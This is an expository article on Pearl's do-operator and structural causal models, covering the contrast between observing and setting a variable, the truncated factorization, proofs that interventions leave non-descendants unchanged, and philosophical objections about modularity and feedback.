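# Pearl's do-operator: how interventions change effects but not causes in learned models

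## Causal models and the difference between observing and setting

The do-operator is mathematical notation for setting a variable to a value from outside a system, rather than observing that it has that value. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, introduced it in the mid-1990s as part of a general theory of cause and effect. Epidemiologists, statisticians and social scientists adopted the theory, and machine-learning researchers now use it to build models that generate images and other data.

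A barometer shows why such a notation is useful. Its needle drops when air pressure falls, and falling pressure also tends to bring storms, so someone who sees a low reading has good reason to expect bad weather. Someone who opens the case and pushes the needle down to the same reading learns nothing about the weather and doesn't change it. In *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect* (2009), the printed text of a 1996 lecture, Pearl uses the barometer to challenge David Hume's view that people get their idea of causation from seeing two things constantly go together. Barometer readings and rain constantly go together, but nobody thinks one causes the other.

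The barometer is not a real cause of the weather, because manipulating it does not change the weather. The commonsense version of this idea, roughly as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, is that if C is genuinely a cause of E, then manipulating C in the right way should change E.

Ordinary probability theory has no symbol for setting a barometer's needle by hand. It has P(storm | low reading), the probability of a storm given that one sees a low reading, and the vertical bar always refers to seeing. Early artificial intelligence programs ran into the same gap. Pearl describes telling a computer that wet grass means it rained and that breaking a certain bottle will make the grass wet. The computer concludes that if we break the bottle, it rained. The first rule describes what wet grass is evidence for and the second describes what an action causes,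 but plain logic chains them together without distinguishing the two.

### Equations with a direction

Pearl's remedy starts from a structural causal model, which consists of a set of equations and a probability distribution over noise terms. There is one equation per variable, and it computes that variable from its direct causes and its own noise term. The noise term stands for everything outside the model that influences the variable. Noise terms are also called exogenous variables, and the variables that have equations are called endogenous. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes the model as a sequence of assignments that generates a joint distribution starting from independent noise.

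A small example will do for most purposes:

X := U_X,  Y := X + U_Y,  Z := X + Y + U_Z

The noise terms U_X, U_Y and U_Z are independent of one another, and each follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. X, Y and Z don't represent any particular quantities.

The causal graph of a model is a diagram with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Here, the arrows go from X to Y, from X to Z, and from Y to Z. A parent is a direct cause, so X is a parent of Y, and both X and Y are parents of Z. An ancestor is a direct or indirect cause, and a descendant is a direct or indirect effect. Y and Z are therefore descendants of X, and Z has X and Y as ancestors but has no descendants.

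The missing arrows in a causal graph matter more than the ones present. *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) points out that an arrow only allows for an influence, whose strength is still unknown and might be tiny. A missing arrow means the influence is assumed to be zero. Drawing the example's graph without an arrow from Z to Y therefore assumes that no change to Z will ever affect Y. Making the noise terms independent is a similar assumption, since it rules out any hidden factor that affects two of the variables at once.

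The equation Y := X + U_Y means that X and U_Y determine Y, and unlike an ordinary equation, it can't be reversed. Pearl illustrates the problem with ordinary equations using a disease of severity x and a symptom of severity y, linked by y = βx + u, where β measures how strongly the disease drives the symptom and u collects the symptom's other causes. Algebra permits rewriting this as x = (y − u)/β, which is just as true of the numbers but looks as if the symptom caused the disease. The geneticist Sewall Wright solved this problem in the 1920s by putting a diagram with arrows next to the equations. The := sign shows the direction of causation within the equation itself, and *Interventionist Counterfactuals on Causal Teams* (2019) adopts it specifically to show that the equation is non-reversible. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, keep the ordinary equal sign but compare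 it to an assignment statement in a programming language, which computes the right-hand side and stores the result in the variable on the left.

Pearl uses two circuits to show that the direction of the equations in a causal model is more than notation. The first has a multiplier that doubles its input X to give Y, and an adder that adds 1 to Y to give Z, so Y = 2X and Z = Y + 1. The second reverses these equations, taking Z as its input and computing Y = Z − 1 and then X = Y/2. In normal operation, the two circuits satisfy the same equations. But if an engineer forces the wire carrying Y to 0, Z changes in the first circuit and X changes in the second. Predicting the effect of tampering therefore requires knowing which circuit it is, which can't be determined from the algebra alone.

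Once the direction is fixed, we can sample from the model by drawing the noise terms and then computing each variable after its parents. Suppose the draws are U_X = 1, U_Y = −0.5 and U_Z = 0.25. Then X is 1, Y is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and Z is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75. Deleu (2025), in *Generative Flow Networks*, calls this procedure ancestral sampling. It requires a graph without loops, so that every cause can be computed before its effects. In that case, as Halpern and Pearl note, each setting of the noise terms yields exactly one solution for the other variables. With loops there may be several solutions, or none.

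### Conditioning and confounding

Conditioning on a variable means looking only at the cases in which it was observed to have a certain value. *The Effects of Interventions* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) contrasts this with intervening, which changes the system instead of only narrowing the set of cases.

Suppose we draw a million samples from the running example and keep only those where Y is very close to 2. The average of X in these samples is about 1, although its average over all samples is 0. Selecting the samples does not change the value of X in any of them. The average is higher because Y is the sum of two equally variable quantities, X and U_Y, so when the sum is 2, the best guess is that each contributed half. As in the barometer example, observing the effect gives information about its cause.

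The average of Z among the same samples is about 3. Two of those three units come from Y, through the equation for Z. The other comes from X, which tends to be high when Y is high and also affects Z directly. Setting Y to 2 would produce the two units from Y but not the one from X.

That extra unit comes from a confounder, a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlated even if neither affects the other. In the example, Y does affect Z, and the confounder X inflates the association. In other cases, the confounder accounts for the whole association. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell give the example of ice cream sales and violent crime, which are correlated because both rise in hot weather. Air pressure is the confounder for the barometer and the storm.

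*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which someone rolls two dice and reports only their sum and their difference. The difference is 0 with probability 1/6. If the sum is observed to be 2, both dice show 1, so the difference must be 0. But if the person decides to report a sum of 2 whatever the dice show, the probability of a zero difference is still 1/6. The dice cause both the sum and the difference, which do not influence each other. Because the dice are exogenous variables here, someone who saw only the two reported numbers would find a strong association but no sign of its source.

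Pearl argues that confounders cannot be identified from data alone. Under a definition many researchers have relied on, roughly, a variable may confound the relation between a cause and an outcome if it is associated with both. The running example shows how this definition fails. If X is the cause and Z is the outcome, Y is associated with both but is not a confounder, because it lies on the path by which X affects Z. Adjusting for Y would remove part of the effect under study. If Y is the cause instead, X is a confounder, although it is associated with Y and Z in much the same way and only the arrows in the causal model distinguish the two cases.

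The noise term U_Z represents whatever acts on Z besides its parents. In a real application, it would stand for actual influences such as genes or income, whether or not anyone can measure them. Noise terms can be confused with residuals, which are what a regression leaves unexplained. In the example, a straight line fitted to predict Z from Y alone has a slope of 1.5, and its residual is 0.5U_X − 0.5U_Y + U_Z. This mixture is uncorrelated with Y by construction and corresponds to no mechanism in the model.

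### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions about a system into three kinds, which he calls the ladder of causation: seeing (what we can infer from one observation about another), doing (what will happen if we act), and imagining (what would have happened in a past case if something had been different). In *The Book of Why*, Pearl and Mackenzie illustrate the step from seeing to doing with a shop manager who wants to know how doubling the price of toothpaste would affect sales of dental floss. Old sales records may include months when toothpaste was expensive, but perhaps a shortage had raised the price at every shop. Those records may then be a poor guide to what would happen if this shop alone raised its price.

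Bareinboim and colleagues work through all three kinds of question for one invented population and get surprisingly different answers. A quarter of the people have a natural resistance to a disease. Nearly all the resistant people have high blood pressure, and nobody else does. Doctors usually prescribe a certain drug to patients with high blood pressure. The drug helps resistant patients, who all survive if they take it. Patients without resistance all die if they take it, though some would survive without it.

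The drug is harmful on average, since 25 percent of people would survive if everyone had to take it and 40 percent would survive if nobody did. Yet 74 percent of the people who took it survived, compared with 32 percent of those who did not, because doctors were unknowingly giving it mostly to people with resistance. In Pearl's notation, the survival rate among those who took the drug is P(Y = 1 | X = 1), and the rate if everyone had to take it is P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)), where do(X = 1) means replacing the doctors' habits with the constant 1.

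The question about imagining is whether the patients who went untreated and died would have lived with the drug. About 2 percent of them would have, namely the few who had resistance. No experiment could establish this directly, since nobody can bring the patients back and treat them. The figure comes from the equations, combined with what we can infer about each patient's noise terms from that patient's history.

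All these numbers are correct for a population whose equations are given. Determining whether a model fits the real world is usually much harder. Pearl argues that every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observational data cannot test.

### Models that generate data

A structural causal model is a generative model, since anyone with its equations and noise distribution can produce any number of artificial samples. In machine learning, "generative model" usually means a neural network that has learned from examples to produce similar samples, such as photographs of faces. Most of the types common in research on causal generation also turn random noise into data, but by default no part of that noise corresponds to a particular variable such as age or hair colour.

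A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained against each other. A generator turns random numbers into samples, and a discriminator learns to distinguish those samples from real data. The basic design has no way to recover the random numbers that would produce a given image.

A variational autoencoder does include one, but it is only approximate. An encoder network maps each data point to a probability distribution over short numerical codes, and a decoder network turns codes back into data. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises differences between the encoder's distributions and a fixed distribution, usually a normal one. Deleu derives this objective as a lower bound on the log-probability the model assigns to the data.

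A normalizing flow transforms noise into data through a chain of invertible functions. Running the chain backwards recovers the exact noise behind any sample, and invertibility also lets us compute the sample's exact probability density.

A diffusion model learns to remove small amounts of noise that training adds to real data. To generate something new, it starts from pure noise and denoises it over many steps.

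An autoregressive sequence model produces its output one element at a time, choosing each from a probability distribution that depends on the elements before it. Most large language models work this way, with words or fragments of words as the elements.

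## What the do-operator does to a model

The intervention do(Y = 3) changes the running example in one place. To apply it, we delete the equation for Y, write 3 wherever Y appears in the other equations, and solve what remains:

X := U_X,  Y := 3,  Z := X + 3 + U_Z

With the earlier noise draw (U_X = 1, U_Y = −0.5, U_Z = 0.25), X is still 1, but Y is 3 instead of 0.5 and Z is 4.25 instead of 1.75. U_Y no longer affects anything, since the intervention removed the only equation that used it. If we draw the noise terms many times and solve the altered equations each time, the values of X and Z follow the interventional distribution P(X, Z | do(Y = 3)).

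An intervention produces a complete new model. In *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, Galhotra and Halpern (2024) write the model that results from setting Y to 3 as M with the subscript Y ← 3. They define it as identical to the old model M except that the equation for Y is replaced by Y = 3. We can sample from the new model, condition within it, or intervene on it again.

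On the causal graph, do(Y = 3) deletes the arrow from X to Y and leaves both arrows into Z. The graph looks the same after do(Y = 4), because it doesn't record the value we assign to Y. Deleting arrows is therefore not the same operation as replacing equations, though people often treat them as the same. Makhija (2026), in *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator*, proves how the two are related and checks the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. We get the same graph whether we replace the equations first and then draw the dependencies that remain, or draw the dependencies first and then delete the arrows into the variables we set. This is because a variable with a constant equation depends on nothing, so no arrow enters it, and every other variable keeps its equation and therefore its arrows. The two graphs can differ only if someone has drawn an arrow that the equations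 never use.

Makhija also proves rules for repeated interventions. Setting Y to 3 and then to 4 gives the same model as setting it directly to 4, and the order of interventions on different variables doesn't matter.

All this assumes that one equation can change without changing the others, which Pearl calls the autonomy of the mechanisms. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) gives the example of a garden hose. Turning it on wets the ground but doesn't affect how rain wets the ground. In *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, Pearl (1995) describes farmers who decide which plots to fumigate based partly on how many eelworms they had last year. Intervening on fumigation deletes the equation for the farmers' decision and keeps the equations for eelworms and oats. If farmers who had to fumigate also switched to another variety of oats, the equation for the yield would change too, and the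 prediction would be wrong. Autonomy is guaranteed in a computer program that runs the equations, because anyone can overwrite one line and leave the rest alone.

### The factor that disappears

When the noise terms are independent and the graph has no loops, the joint distribution is a product with one factor per variable, namely the probability of that variable given its parents. For the running example, this is

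P(x, y, z) = P(x) · P(y | x) · P(z | x, y)

where each P is a probability density, because the variables are continuous. The intervention do(Y = 3) removes the middle factor and puts 3 in place of y in the last one:

P(x, z | do(Y = 3)) = P(x) · P(z | x, 3)

do(X_i = x′) removes the factor for X_i from the product, keeps the others, and gives probability zero to any outcome in which X_i is not x′. The result is called the truncated factorization. The remaining factors all come from the distribution before the intervention, so researchers who have measured every parent of X_i can estimate them without an experiment.

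Conditioning keeps the middle factor and divides by the overall probability of what we observed:

P(x, z | Y = 3) = P(x) · P(3 | x) · P(z | x, 3) / P(3)

The two distributions therefore differ by a factor of P(3 | x) / P(3), a weight that is large for values of x that make Y = 3 likely and small for the rest. Given x, Y follows a normal distribution with mean x and variance 1, so the weight is largest at x = 3. X has mean 0 and variance 1. Multiplying two bell curves of equal width, centred at 0 and 3, gives a narrower one halfway between them, with mean 1.5 and variance 0.5. Under the intervention there is no such weight, so X keeps its mean of 0 and variance of 1.

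Z equals X + 3 + U_Z in both cases, so its mean is 3 more than X's, and U_Z adds 1 to the variance.

| | Mean of X | Variance of X | Mean of Z | Variance of Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Observing Y = 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Setting Y to 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The example comes from *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022), which gives 0.5 as the variance of Z after observing Y = 3. That figure leaves out the contribution of U_Z, and the correct value is 1.5.

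Z is less predictable when we set Y than when we observe it, because observing Y also narrows down X, which affects Z. Setting Y one unit higher raises Z by 1 on average, less than the slope of 1.5 from the earlier regression, which applies to observed values of Y.

Observing X = x and setting X = x give the same distribution over the other variables. X has no parents, so its factor is P(x). An intervention deletes this factor, and conditioning cancels it by dividing by P(x).

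At the other extreme, an association can vanish, as it did with the two dice. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) contains a formal proof that when two variables copy the same coin toss, observing one of them and setting it lead to different results. The proof holds for any coin that can land either way.

### From Haavelmo to do(x)

The procedure is about fifty years older than the notation. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, traces it to a 1943 paper by the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo. Haavelmo considered two equations in which x and y affect each other, y = ax + ε₁ and x = by + ε₂, and showed that ax is not the average of y among cases with a given x. To explain what a means, he turned from passive prediction to government planning and considered a government that decides to hold national income at a fixed level. He kept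 the equations for consumption and investment and changed only the one for income, adding a term for government spending that adjusts to keep income constant.

Robert Strotz and Herman Wold simplified this in 1960 by "wiping out" the equation. In 1993 the philosophers Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, and separately Pearl, worked out that this removes the arrows into the manipulated variable in a causal graph. The epidemiologist James Robins had already published a formula equivalent to the truncated factorization in 1986. In a 1995 paper, Pearl combined these results and wrote the operation as set(X = x). The notation do(X = x) became standard later.

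The lack of a notation for setting a variable had caused confusion. In 1992 the economist Arthur Goldberger argued that ax in Haavelmo's first equation is the expected value of y if x were fixed. The statistician Nanny Wermuth replied that it can't be, because it differs from the expected value of y given x. According to Pearl, both quoted Haavelmo against the other and both were right, since Goldberger was talking about setting x and Wermuth about observing it.

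### Regime variables and other mechanisms

An intervention can also be represented by an extra variable in the model, as Peña describes in the lecture slides *Causal Inference with Graphical Models*. We add a variable F with an arrow into Y. F is either "idle" or an instruction such as do(3). When F is idle, Y follows its usual distribution given X. When F is do(3), Y equals 3 with probability 1, whatever X is. Conditioning on F = do(3) then gives the same distribution as deleting the equation for Y. How often F takes each value doesn't matter, because we only look at cases where F is do(3).

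Adding a variable that switches between "idle" and do(a) lets ordinary probability theory handle interventions, but it makes the model larger. The model's equations are still needed to work out the probabilities after an intervention from those before it. *The operational no-signalling constraints and their implications* (2025), a physics paper, uses the same switch without assuming a causal model, so the probabilities before an intervention don't determine those after it. The paper requires only that nobody can use an intervention to send information outside their own future.

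The new equation does not have to be a constant. *Causality in the human niche* describes a more general form of intervention, which replaces a variable's mechanism with any other mechanism for that variable. This changes one factor of the joint distribution and leaves the rest as they were. A hospital that gives its doctors a new prescribing rule is intervening in this wider sense, even if the new rule still depends on the patient's blood pressure.

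In the running example, three different interventions raise the mean of Y to 3. Each gives Z a mean of 3, but the variance of Z differs. Setting Y to the constant 3 gives Z a variance of 2. Drawing Y from a normal distribution with mean 3 and variance 1, independently of X, gives Z a variance of 3. Adding 3 to whatever Y would have been, so that Y := X + 3 + U_Y, gives Z a variance of 6, because X still affects Z through Y as well as directly. The first two interventions cut the arrow from X to Y and are called perfect. The third leaves the arrow in place and is called imperfect, or soft. The distribution of X is the same in all three cases.

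### Lowering cholesterol

Setting Y to 3 in a model means editing an equation, but it is less clear what it would mean to set a person's total cholesterol. Total cholesterol includes low-density lipoprotein (LDL), which is bad for the heart, and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which is often considered protective. A drug might lower one, while a diet might lower the other.

Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, illustrate this problem with invented numbers. LDL and HDL are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a heart disease score averages twice the LDL minus the HDL. A researcher who has measured only total cholesterol and heart disease will find that the score rises by half a point per unit of cholesterol, and may build a model in which cholesterol causes heart disease at that rate. But raising total cholesterol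 by one unit raises the score by 2 if the increase is in LDL and lowers it by 1 if the increase is in HDL. The model's figure is correct if the increase is split equally between the two, and there is no particular reason to expect an equal split.

Obesity raises the same difficulty. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, describe it as a classic example of an ill-defined treatment. They are discussing a rival framework, potential outcomes, which assigns each person one outcome for each treatment they might receive. This assumes that each treatment has only one version, but there are many ways to have a body mass index above 30. They note that structural causal models typically assume that interventions on all variables are well defined.

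Pearl has replied to this objection several times. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018), Pearl observes that factors such as gender and race plainly have consequences, although they do not fit the idea of a cause as something an experimenter controls. On the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, Pearl separates the claim that obesity kills, which does not depend on how anyone becomes obese, from the claim that soda kills, which concerns one route to obesity. A single model is enough to evaluate both claims if it includes what is specific to each route. If a policy I is meant to change X but also has side effects, Pearl holds that the right question concerns do(I), and that asking about do(X = x) instead is the questioner's mistake.

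Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, gives three uses for do(X = x) when nobody can carry out the intervention. It sets a theoretical limit on what future interventions could achieve, it constrains the effects of interventions that are already possible, and it can serve as an intermediate step in calculating those effects. Pearl concludes that researchers need not distinguish variables they can manipulate from those they can't.

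Peña's slides support this with a case in which a feasible experiment reveals the effect of an infeasible intervention. Suppose we can't set people's cholesterol but can set their diets. If diet affects the heart only through cholesterol, and nothing else confounds cholesterol and heart disease once everyone eats the same diet, then the effect of do(cholesterol = x) equals the association between cholesterol and heart disease among people on that diet.

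But those conditions are demanding, and the LDL example shows where Pearl's reply fails. If the model includes both LDL and HDL, each drug or diet has a definite effect. If it includes only their sum, do(total cholesterol = x) still has a precise value in the model, but that value may not match the effect of any treatment. The reply is therefore only as good as the modeller's choice of variables. Sex and race pose a further problem, because no one can run the randomized trial that would test an arrow from either. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) notes that researchers frequently regard models with such arrows as unfalsifiable for this reason.

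### Which actions count as interventions

Jørgensen and colleagues think the trouble extends to variables that seem easy to manipulate, and they illustrate it with a dialogue. Omar has measured two quantities, A and B, which have the same joint distribution as X and Y in the running example. Sofia is sure that A causes B, and predicts that if Omar sets B to 5, A will keep its mean of 0 and variance of 1. Omar's first attempt does not bring B to 5. On his second attempt, B is always 5 but A is always 1, and Sofia objects that he must have intervened on A as well. On his third attempt, B is 5 and A has its original distribution, and Sofia declares her prediction confirmed.

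Sofia would have rejected any other result. Someone who believed that B causes A could likewise have rejected Omar's third attempt. They would expect setting B to 5 to give A a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 0.5, so they would conclude that the attempt had disturbed A and that Omar should keep trying until A matched their prediction. If an action counts as do(B = 5) only when it produces the distribution that the model predicts, then every model that fits the original observations passes every test.

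Jørgensen and colleagues prove that four reasonable requirements together imply Sofia's rule, so a better rule would have to violate at least one of them. Suppose an action changes the distribution of the variables and we classify that action as the intervention d.

Suppose we classify an action as an intervention d. An action should count as an intervention only if it creates no dependencies that the graph rules out, so some intervention e in the model, perhaps a complicated one on several variables, must reproduce the action's results exactly. An action that behaves just like an intervention should count as that intervention, so our action is also an instance of e. This holds even if we leave e off our list, because an action's classification should not depend on which other interventions we are considering. One action should not count as two interventions with different predictions, so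 d and e must predict the same distribution. The prediction for d was therefore correct, and by the same argument no prediction can ever fail.

We can avoid this problem only by giving up at least one requirement. We could accept only perfect interventions and refuse to explain away a surprising result by calling the intervention soft. The cholesterol model then fails, as it should. An action that raises average LDL by 1 gives total cholesterol the same distribution as a perfect intervention on total cholesterol would, but the average heart disease score rises by 2, while the model predicts a rise of one half. A researcher could discover this mismatch without knowing that LDL exists. Another option is to insist that every action is an intervention on a single variable. However, if the range of possible actions is wide enough, both rules also reject models that most people would consider sensible.

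Jørgensen and colleagues also consider counting only the simplest action that achieves the desired setting as an intervention. They imagine a study of how a week of smoking affects the heart, in which participants exercise vigorously to compensate. Smoking and exercising is a more complicated change than smoking alone, so it would not count as an intervention on smoking. This is close to how people ordinarily reason, but it requires a measure of simplicity. In another of their examples, a person can go to one of three places on the left, two of which carry a reward and one a penalty. A model that knows only "left" and "right" predicts a reward two times out of three for going left. This is correct if the simplest way of going left is to choose among the three places at random. But if the simplest way is to take the fewest steps, the prediction is wrong, because the person always ends up at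 the nearest place, which carries the penalty.

Working scientists seldom have Sofia and Omar's argument, because experimental protocols and shared background knowledge usually settle what counts as changing B alone, so the proof is no reason to distrust a well-run drug trial. It matters more where such conventions are missing. Jørgensen and colleagues mention the example of an intervention to make a language model more honest, which developers could attempt by training it on human feedback or on a written set of principles. Nobody has established whether these are two versions of one intervention or two different interventions, and anyone making a causal claim about "honesty" would need to specify what else about the model may change.

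## Why an intervention on an effect leaves its causes unchanged

Setting Y to 3 in the running example changed Z but not X. The same asymmetry holds for every intervention in every model without loops. In the paper about the farmers and their eelworms, Pearl writes that an intervention on a variable can affect only that variable's descendants in the causal graph. He introduces this claim with "clearly" and gives no separate proof.

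Suppose a model's graph has no loops and its noise terms are fixed at any values. Let W be any variable other than the intervention's target and the target's descendants. Then W has the same value after the intervention as before it, whatever value we give the target.

An intervention on a variable leaves all its non-descendants unchanged, not only its causes. A storm is neither a cause nor an effect of a barometer reading, so moving the needle doesn't change the storm. An intervention can change only descendants, but it may not change all of them. If the equation for Z were Z := X − Y + U_Z, and Y rose by one unit whenever X did, raising X by one unit would raise Z by one unit directly and lower it by one unit through Y, so no intervention on X would change Z.

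### Two proofs

We can prove the claim by solving the equations in causal order. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, describe this as starting at the top of the graph and working down. Because the graph has no loops, we can list the variables so that each comes after all its parents. We then compute each value in that order twice from the same noise terms, once with the original equations and once with the altered ones.

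If a variable W is neither the target nor one of its descendants, the same is true of W's parents, since otherwise W would be a descendant too. So if the two computations agree on all earlier variables of this kind, they agree on W's parents. W also has the same equation and noise term in both, so they agree on W. Repeating this argument down the list shows that the computations can disagree only at the target and its descendants.

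With the earlier noise draw, X was 1, Y was 0.5 and Z was 1.75. After do(Z = 10), X and Y are still 1 and 0.5, because neither of their equations includes Z. X, Y and U_Z still add up to 1.75, but that sum no longer determines Z.

The claim also follows from the truncated factorization, which for do(Y = 3) is P(x) · P(z | x, 3). To get the distribution of X alone, we add up the probabilities over all values of Z, which for a continuous variable means integrating. For any given x, the probabilities of all possible values of Z total 1, so that factor drops out:

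∫ P(x) · P(z | x, 3) dz = P(x)

In a larger model, we sum out the descendants one at a time, starting with the last in causal order. That descendant appears only in its own factor, because any variable that had it as a parent would be a later descendant. Its factor therefore sums to 1 and drops out, and we can then remove the next-to-last descendant in the same way. Once all the descendants are gone, only the factors for the other variables remain, and none of them contains the target. In the original model, the target also has its own factor, but that sums to 1 too, leaving the same product.

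Solving the equations shows that X stays the same in every case, whereas summing shows only that its overall distribution stays the same, which could also happen if individual changes cancelled out. Solving the equations also works when the noise terms are correlated, as they are when a model leaves out a confounder, but the truncated factorization requires them to be independent.

Both proofs rely on a causal order, and *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) points out that systems with feedback don't have one. The proofs also rely on the equations being autonomous, a property philosophers usually call modularity. This property holds by definition in a model but is an assumption about a physical system.

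### Influence and information

Suppose we set Y to 3 and then observe that Z is 5. Since Z is now X + 3 + U_Z, X and U_Z must add up to 2. They have the same variance, so the best guess is that each is 1. The expected value of X has risen from 0 to 1 because observing Z gave us information about X, not because the intervention changed it. In symbols, P(x | do(Y = 3)) equals P(x), but P(x | do(Y = 3), Z = 5) does not.

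Selecting cases by their value of Z can make an intervention on Y appear to change X. Suppose an experiment sets Y to 3 in one group and to 4 in another, and X has a mean of 0 in both. An analyst then discards every case except those where Z is close to 5. Among the remaining cases, the mean of X is 1 in the group with Y = 3 but 0.5 in the group with Y = 4, where X and U_Z only have to add up to about 1. The intervention didn't change X in any of the cases. The means differ because the analyst kept different sorts of cases from the two groups.

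Something similar happens in a drug trial that looks only at survivors. If the drug saves frail patients who would otherwise have died, the survivors who took it will have been frailer at the start than those who did not, even though the drug made nobody frail. This kind of error is one reason that Pearl's back-door criterion, a test on the causal graph for which variables an analyst can safely adjust for, rules out all descendants of the treatment.

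### Parts that cannot change separately

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has persistently criticized modularity. In *Modularity* (2001), she distinguishes two meanings of the word. The first is that for each effect there could be another system with the same laws, except that the law for that effect holds it at some chosen value. This is close to Pearl's replacement of one equation. The second is that each effect has a cause of its own, which affects nothing else directly and can push the effect to any value, as U_Y can with Y. The paper argues against the second claim, but Cartwright also sees no grounds for assuming that laws can always change one at a time.

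Her main example is a toaster. Heat expands a sensor until it touches a plate and completes a circuit. An electromagnet then pulls back a catch and frees a lever, and the moving lever pushes the rack open and breaks the circuit. The rack is bolted to the lever and must move exactly as it does, so no cause can move the rack alone.

The bolt also makes it harder to defend the claim that interventions affect only descendants. The lever moves the rack, so a causal graph of the toaster would have an arrow from lever to rack and none back. But holding the rack still also holds the lever still. A defender of the claim could add an arrow from rack to lever, which makes a loop, or deny that holding the rack is an intervention on the rack alone.

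James Woodward, a philosopher with his own account of causes in terms of interventions, has a rule that supports the denial. In *Flagpoles anyone?* (Woodward, 2022), he requires an intervention on a variable to work through some relationship distinct from the one under test. Without such a relationship, he says, intervening is impossible. He notes that Pearl does not seem to impose this condition. Under Woodward's rule, still no intervention on the rack changes the lever, but only because there are no interventions on the rack.

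In *Causation*, Cartwright gives a second example, a car's carburettor. The amount of petrol in its chamber depends on the airflow, the air pressure and several other quantities, and all the equations linking them depend on the carburettor's shape. Pearl had illustrated modularity with a circuit in which every connection had its own physical part. Cartwright objects that this would waste space and material in a carburettor, where the engineer's skill lies in making one shape do several jobs. Widening the narrow air passage to let more petrol through also changes the pressure drop that sucks the petrol in, and will probably have the opposite effect.

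If modularity were part of the meaning of causation, it would be impossible to build a bomb that nobody can defuse. Suppose an engineer seals a mechanism so that no one can alter one step without altering all of them. On that definition, we would have to say either that such a mechanism can't exist or that its steps don't cause one another, and Cartwright finds both answers odd.

The best-known defence comes from Woodward and the philosopher Daniel Hausman. It concerns the causal Markov condition, roughly the principle that once we know a variable's direct causes, the variables it does not affect carry no further information about it. In *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, Hausman and Woodward (1999) argue that this principle is implicit in the idea that we can use causes to manipulate their effects, so that giving up one means giving up the other. In *Modularity and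 the Causal Markov Condition*, Hausman and Woodward (2004) concede that Cartwright had exposed gaps in the argument and try to rebuild it. In a companion paper, *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition* (Hausman and Woodward, 2004), they add that if the principle were violated, correlations would arise spontaneously, which people who think of causes as means of control do not expect.

Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, argues that their premise is really that any relation which passes a certain kind of test is causal, not that causes can be used to manipulate effects. On her reading, the premise leaves open whether every causal relation could pass the test. She also maintains that the proof is invalid.

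Hausman had earlier offered a more empirical reason to expect modularity. He argued that the full set of causes of anything is so complicated that two factors will nearly always have some causes they don't share, and someone could use those to manipulate the factors separately. Cartwright accepts that this may be plausible for one-off events, but not for a device that behaves the same way every time because of a single underlying structure.

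The toaster example seems enough to show that modularity is not part of what people ordinarily mean by "cause". This does only limited harm to Pearl's operator. Cartwright does not want to discard modularity, and she accepts that it makes sense to ask what an intervention would do in a modular system. Her objection means that anyone who applies the operator to a particular system has to check that its parts can change one at a time.

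### Feedback

Feedback is a more serious challenge, because it is common in nature and the proofs don't cover it. Consider two variables that affect each other, leaving out the noise terms for simplicity:

X := 0.5Y + 1,  Y := 0.5X + 1

Only X = 2 and Y = 2 satisfy both equations. If we hold Y at 4, we remove the equation for Y, and the equation for X gives X = 3. The intervention on Y has changed X, even though X is a cause of Y.

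Pearl's sentence about descendants still holds here, since X is both a descendant and an ancestor of Y. According to *Modeling Discrete Interventional Data using Directed Cyclic Graphical Models* (2012), an intervention on one variable in a two-way loop leaves only the arrow pointing away from the target. The simpler idea that an intervention leaves causes unchanged is true only of causes that aren't also effects of the target. If the 1 in the equation for X were a separate variable with no arrows into it, holding Y at 4 would leave that variable at 1.

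The loop disappears if we keep track of time. Suppose X at time t is 0.5 times Y at time t − 1, plus 1, and Y depends on X in the same way. Both start at 2. The table compares holding Y at 4 from time 1 onwards with setting it to 4 only at time 1, then letting it follow its equation again.

| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, with Y held at 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
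| Y, held at 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| X, after one push to Y | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.25 | 2 |
| Y, after one push | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.125 |

Every arrow now runs from one time step to the next, so the graph has no loops and both proofs apply. The intervention leaves the values of X at times 0 and 1 unchanged and changes only later ones. The original graph had a loop because it represented all the values of X over time as one variable.

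The effect of a single push passes back and forth between the variables, halving at each step, until both are practically back at 2. Steele, Weinberger and colleagues (2026), in *Modifying causal models to distinguish between transient and lasting causal effects*, think medical researchers pay too little attention to effects that fade in this way. In one example, a treatment cuts the volume of a tumour's aggressive cells by 60 percent. The remaining cells grow by the same law as before, so the treatment delays the tumour's growth by ten time units but doesn't change its final size. Whether the treatment seems to work therefore depends on the time of measurement, and an ordinary causal graph can't distinguish an effect that fades from one that lasts. They argue that a lasting effect requires an intervention on the dynamics, meaning the numbers in the equations that govern the tumour's growth.

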